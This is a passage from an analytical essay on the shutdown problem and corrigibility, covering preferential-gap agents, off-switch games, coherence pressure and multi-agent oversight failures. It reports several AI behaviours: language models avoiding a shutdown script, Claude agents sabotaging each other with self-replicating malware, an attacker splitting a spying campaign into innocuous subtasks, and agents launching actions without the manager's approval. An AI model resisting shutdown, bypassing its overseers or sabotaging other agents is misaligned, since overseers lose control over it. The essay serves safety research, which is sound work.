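A second proposal deals with shutdown directly. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a run that ends after 10 calls and one that ends after 40. If the long run becomes slightly better, the agent will prefer it and may resist a stop command, and if the short run does, the agent may try to get itself stopped. Such an agent is therefore neutral about shutdown only when the two runs have exactly equal value, which will rarely happen.

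*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) suggests dropping completeness. The agent would prefer one run to another only if both last the same number of steps. It would have a preferential gap between runs of different lengths, meaning that no improvement to either run would make it prefer one to the other.

In practice, an agent doesn't know how long it will run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. The next table gives an example, with illustrative numbers, in which the coder could block the stop command before starting work.

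| Action | Utility if the run ends at call 10 | Utility if it ends at call 40 | Chance of reaching call 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start work | 4 | 9 | 50% |
| Block the stop command first | 3 | 8 | 95% |

An ordinary maximizer blocks, because blocking has an expected utility of 7.75 and starting work has 6.5. Thornley's agent ignores the last column. It starts work, because blocking gives it one point less at either length. The argument does not cover interference that loses no points.

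Although its design gives up an axiom of expected-utility theory, this agent is still easy to describe with a utility function. Thornley notes that its preferences are complete in deployment, and a forecaster who knew its utilities could predict its choices with most of the usual model, leaving out the probability of each length.

To train such agents, Thornley proposes lowering the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to vary the length at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way to collect coins on a grid, and that the agents came close to the best possible scores for neutrality and for coins collected given the length of the run.

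The same paper objects that neutral agents collect less reward. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button. A standard agent presses the button to reach more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If, for example, the short run yields 1 coin and the long run 10, the neutral agent averages 5.5 coins and the standard agent 10. The difference grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. A neutral coding agent might also make no effort to prevent a crash that would end its job.

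Designers can make an agent safer by changing what it maximizes, without weakening the expected-utility axioms. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a utility maximizer that combines five utility functions in strict order of priority: deference to humans, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can outweigh deference.

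### Do incomplete preferences stay incomplete?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that a system with preferential gaps will tend to close them. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, but the argument applies equally to the bug-repair team.

Suppose the planner ranks a patch with an extra test first, a plain patch second and a rewrite third. The reviewer ranks the rewrite first, the tested patch second and the plain patch third. The team changes its plan only if both agree. Both prefer the tested patch to the plain one, but the team may never adopt the tested patch. If the team has the plain patch and the rewrite becomes available, the planner vetoes the change. If it has the rewrite and the tested patch becomes available, the reviewer vetoes the change.

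The planner and the reviewer could both gain from a deal in which the planner stops vetoing moves from the plain patch to the rewrite and the reviewer stops vetoing moves from the rewrite to the tested patch. Suppose, for illustration, that over 100 jobs the planner's concession would turn 20 plain patches into rewrites and the reviewer's would turn 40 rewrites into tested patches. If the reviewer's concession applies in a random half of the jobs, the net effect is that 20 plain patches become tested ones and the number of rewrites stays the same, which both prefer. With both concessions in force, the team has a complete ranking, so a utility function describes its preferences.

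Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps in the argument. It assumes that both parties expect the same offers. It also assumes that the parties look ahead when they make the deal but not when they use their vetoes. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes more sense if a designer or a training process completes the preferences in advance.

Thornley replies that an agent that sticks to a plan can already refuse bad trades, so it has no reason to complete its preferences. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones like this. Thornley answers that a designer only needs the behavior to be possible. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's position with formal theorems.

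*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) raises a different worry, that a single-number reward presumably cannot train an agent to have a gap between two options. This is partly a disagreement about definitions. In that post, an agent with a gap refuses to trade either option for the other, whereas Thornley's agent chooses between them at random, which a reward can encourage.

Thornley's reply rebuts the claim that gaps must leave an agent worse off, but other people could still close the gaps. The vetoes in the bug-repair team are rules in the scaffold, so an engineer who noticed how often the team ended up with plain patches would probably change those rules, even if no component had tried to.

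### How strong is the pressure toward coherence?

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that agents face a general pressure of this kind. Although any behavior fits some utility function, an agent with conflicting preferences may have a reason to change. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second probably will once its couple agrees.

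In another of Grace's examples, an assistant buys a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered.

Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to more coherent agents. An agent might reform itself, its makers or a selection process might reform it, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that to reform itself, an agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, lose enough for it to matter, want to fix it and have the power to change its own preferences. But according to the page, the pressure towards coherence may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Humans, for example, still make inconsistent choices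 after hundreds of thousands of years.

A composite agent may not meet the first requirement. If a different instance made each of the three gym purchases, none of them saw the whole loss. Pressure from the people who build and run the system seems more likely, and its strength depends on how they build and run it.

One source is training the whole scaffold on a single reward. Suppose the planner skips a test that would add 2 points of quality to save 2 calls, while the coder uses 5 calls on polish that adds 1 point (all numbers in these examples are illustrative). Keeping the test and skipping the polish would add 1 point and save 3 calls. A reward equal to quality minus half a point per call would penalize both mistakes and push the planner and the coder towards the same trade-off. Training them separately might never reveal the inconsistency. But the result is coherent only with respect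 to the reward. If quality is measured by visible tests, the team may become consistently good at passing those tests, whether or not the code is good.

Selection among designs is slower. Suppose a wasteful scaffold fixes 65 percent of bugs and a better one fixes 67 percent. If a company tries each on 200 jobs, the better design will come out ahead only about two times in three, compared with about 98 percent of the time if it tries each on 5,000. Selection is therefore a weak pressure except at companies with a lot of data, where it is strong.

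Voting over runs makes each choice more repeatable. If a single run picks the patch over the rewrite 70 percent of the time, a majority of 5 runs will pick it 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 will pick it 98 percent of the time. But voting doesn't guarantee coherence, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle even when every run's preferences are transitive. Suppose the options are the patch, the rewrite and a warning in the manual. A third of runs rank them patch, rewrite, warning, from best to worst. Another third rank them rewrite, warning, patch, and the rest rank them warning, patch, rewrite. Two thirds of runs then prefer the patch to the rewrite, two thirds prefer the rewrite to the warning, and two thirds prefer the warning to the patch.

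*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) speculates that agents with one fixed utility function are unnatural, because learning produces values that depend on context. A commenter replied that someone could still build such an agent by placing a mind in a loop that evaluates plans. Composite agents make this easy, because a scaffold can prompt a language model for 20 plans, score each with the same formula and carry out the highest-scoring one. The whole system can then behave much like a maximizer even if the language model has no stable preferences.

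This evidence supports a weaker version of Grace's claim. Builders can create strong pressure toward coherence in a composite agent, but such pressure won't necessarily arise on its own.

### Warnings that need no record of failure

An analyst who gives up the expected-utility model loses a way to anticipate failures that have never happened. For example, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch the robot off. If the robot is uncertain whether the action is good, it can benefit from waiting for the human's judgment.

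Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly when it will wait. Let $\mu$ be the utility that the agent expects from the action, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its belief, and $\beta$ a measure of how often the human chooses badly. If the belief follows a normal distribution, the agent waits when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

When $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the agent waits if $\mu$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If it learns more and $\sigma$ falls to 0.5, the range shrinks to between −0.125 and 0.125. So according to the formula, an agent that has deferred every time so far may stop as it becomes more confident. A step model fitted to its past behavior would predict no change.

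The main warnings drawn from the expected-utility model are that a capable agent will look for loopholes in whatever checks its work, oppose attempts to correct it, and gather access and resources that would help with almost any goal. The next table shows how far the other frameworks can reproduce these warnings.

| Framework | Loopholes | Opposition to correction | Gathering access and resources |
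|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback control | Yes, if the agent can alter its sensor | Partly, if a correction acts as a disturbance | No |
| Step models | Only once they appear in the records | Only once it appears in the records | Only once it appears in the records |
| Organizational theory | Yes, if the agent's interests differ from its principal's | Yes, if members' interests conflict | Partly, if members compete for them |
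| Complex systems | How far a known loophole spreads | How far refusal spreads | How far shared access spreads |
| STPA and FRAM | As a possible cause of loss in STPA | As a possible cause of loss in STPA | As a possible cause of loss in STPA |

Organizational theory does well largely because the principal-agent problem already treats each member as pursuing its own interests, which is a small expected-utility model. A feedback controller can also oppose a correction, as when a thermostat turns up the heating after someone opens a window to cool the room. But the thermostat reacts only after the temperature drops, while a utility maximizer might lock the window in advance. Such preparation is the hardest behavior to predict without the expected-utility model. Examples include acquiring credentials the agent does not yet need and blocking a correction that nobody has ordered.

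The warnings are less useful for predicting how often a behavior occurs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models math problems and told them partway through that a script would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Instrumental convergence predicts the original resistance, but it could not have predicted how much one sentence would change it or that the change would differ so much between models.

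Some of the formal warnings also depend on questionable assumptions about training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behavior in training. If a function favors shutdown in a new situation, the value of being shut down can be swapped with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The new function favors staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. With many such states, most of the functions the agent might have learned oppose shutdown.

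*Revisiting the shutdown problem* replies that agents generalize from training. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Thorstad makes a related objection to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He argues that how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its utility function reveals little about how it will behave under its actual one.

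The warnings are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. The company could let the coder reach a setting that raises its 40-call limit, or a password that the job doesn't require. It could then count how often the coder uses either one in 300 varied jobs, and count again after any training that rewards persistence.

### Harm without a stable utility function

An agent can cause serious harm even if it has no lasting goal to protect. For example, a coding agent with no utility function could delete customers' records once in a thousand jobs, for a different reason each time. In the accidents that STPA examines, every component may work as designed. The variation that Hägele and colleagues measured also grows in long runs.

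Goals that last only for one task can also lead to competent opposition. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents slightly different instructions for working on the same program, such as which programming language to convert it to. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some even used self-replicating malware as sabotage. Their conflicting goals came from their prompts, and testing the same model on a different task might not have revealed this behavior.

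In their safety cases, some companies argue that their models are safe partly because they have found no sign of a harmful goal that persists across situations. Anderson argues that this reasoning fails if a shared situation, such as a page that many instances read or a code repository they all work in, can give them the same harmful goal at once. A forecaster who drops the expected-utility model because an agent's goals keep changing may therefore still need it within a single task.

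### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A group of agents may also be unsafe even if each member passes a safety test. Agrawal and colleagues show this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. In one example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, which they can launch without permission, refer to the marketing manager, or cancel. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes chooses badly. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

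Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If the second agent cancels its campaign, the first expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. The second agent does the same if the first cancels, so both count as corrigible when tested alone. The next table shows what the first agent expects in each case.

| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent cancels |
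|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Ask | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Cancel | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent does best by launching unless the second cancels. If the first agent asked the manager, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. Once the first agent launches, the second does best by launching too. Both therefore bypass the manager, even though the first expects the result to be a loss. No other pair of choices is stable.

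Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. A small departure from that sum is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would ask when alone, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55, so it no longer asks.

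The model is simple: two agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Communication might help them agree to wait, or help them avoid the manager. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) finds conditions under which designers can make an agent corrigible in a two-agent game by giving it suitable uncertainty. But the result of Agrawal and colleagues is a good example of what the expected-utility model can still do. Their model describes each member as a maximizer without assuming that the group is one, and it predicts a failure that testing each member separately would miss.

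*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for such a difference by comparing single agents with organizations of agents on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client in a situation based on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

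With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. To measure the ethics of the proposals, a language model scored them from 1 to 7 on how well they followed principles adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. They also refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for organizations on a scale from 0 to 1.

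Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to two causes. When a manager divided a task, it often left the ethical constraints out of the subtasks. Agents that prepared financial projections or searched the web therefore did not consider ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Agents that did object had little effect, because other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal, because the narrow tasks that limit what each service can do also limit what it can notice. Attackers have exploited the same weakness. Anderson recounts how a hacking group had Claude split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks, then gave these to other instances of Claude.

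The gap depended on the language model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis system. It stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender, because single agents and organizations improved by the same amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. Better training of individual agents can therefore make a group safer, but we can't predict from Shen and colleagues' results on which tasks it will.

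The company could look for the same gap in its own team. It could add a constraint to some bug reports, such as a ban on storing passwords in log files, and give these jobs both to the coder alone and to the whole team. Suppose the coder alone breaks the rule in 2 percent of jobs and the team breaks it in 10 percent. If copying the constraint into every member's prompt lowered the team's rate to 2 percent, the planner had probably been leaving it out of the plan. Adding another reviewer would be less promising, because simple forms of review did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments.
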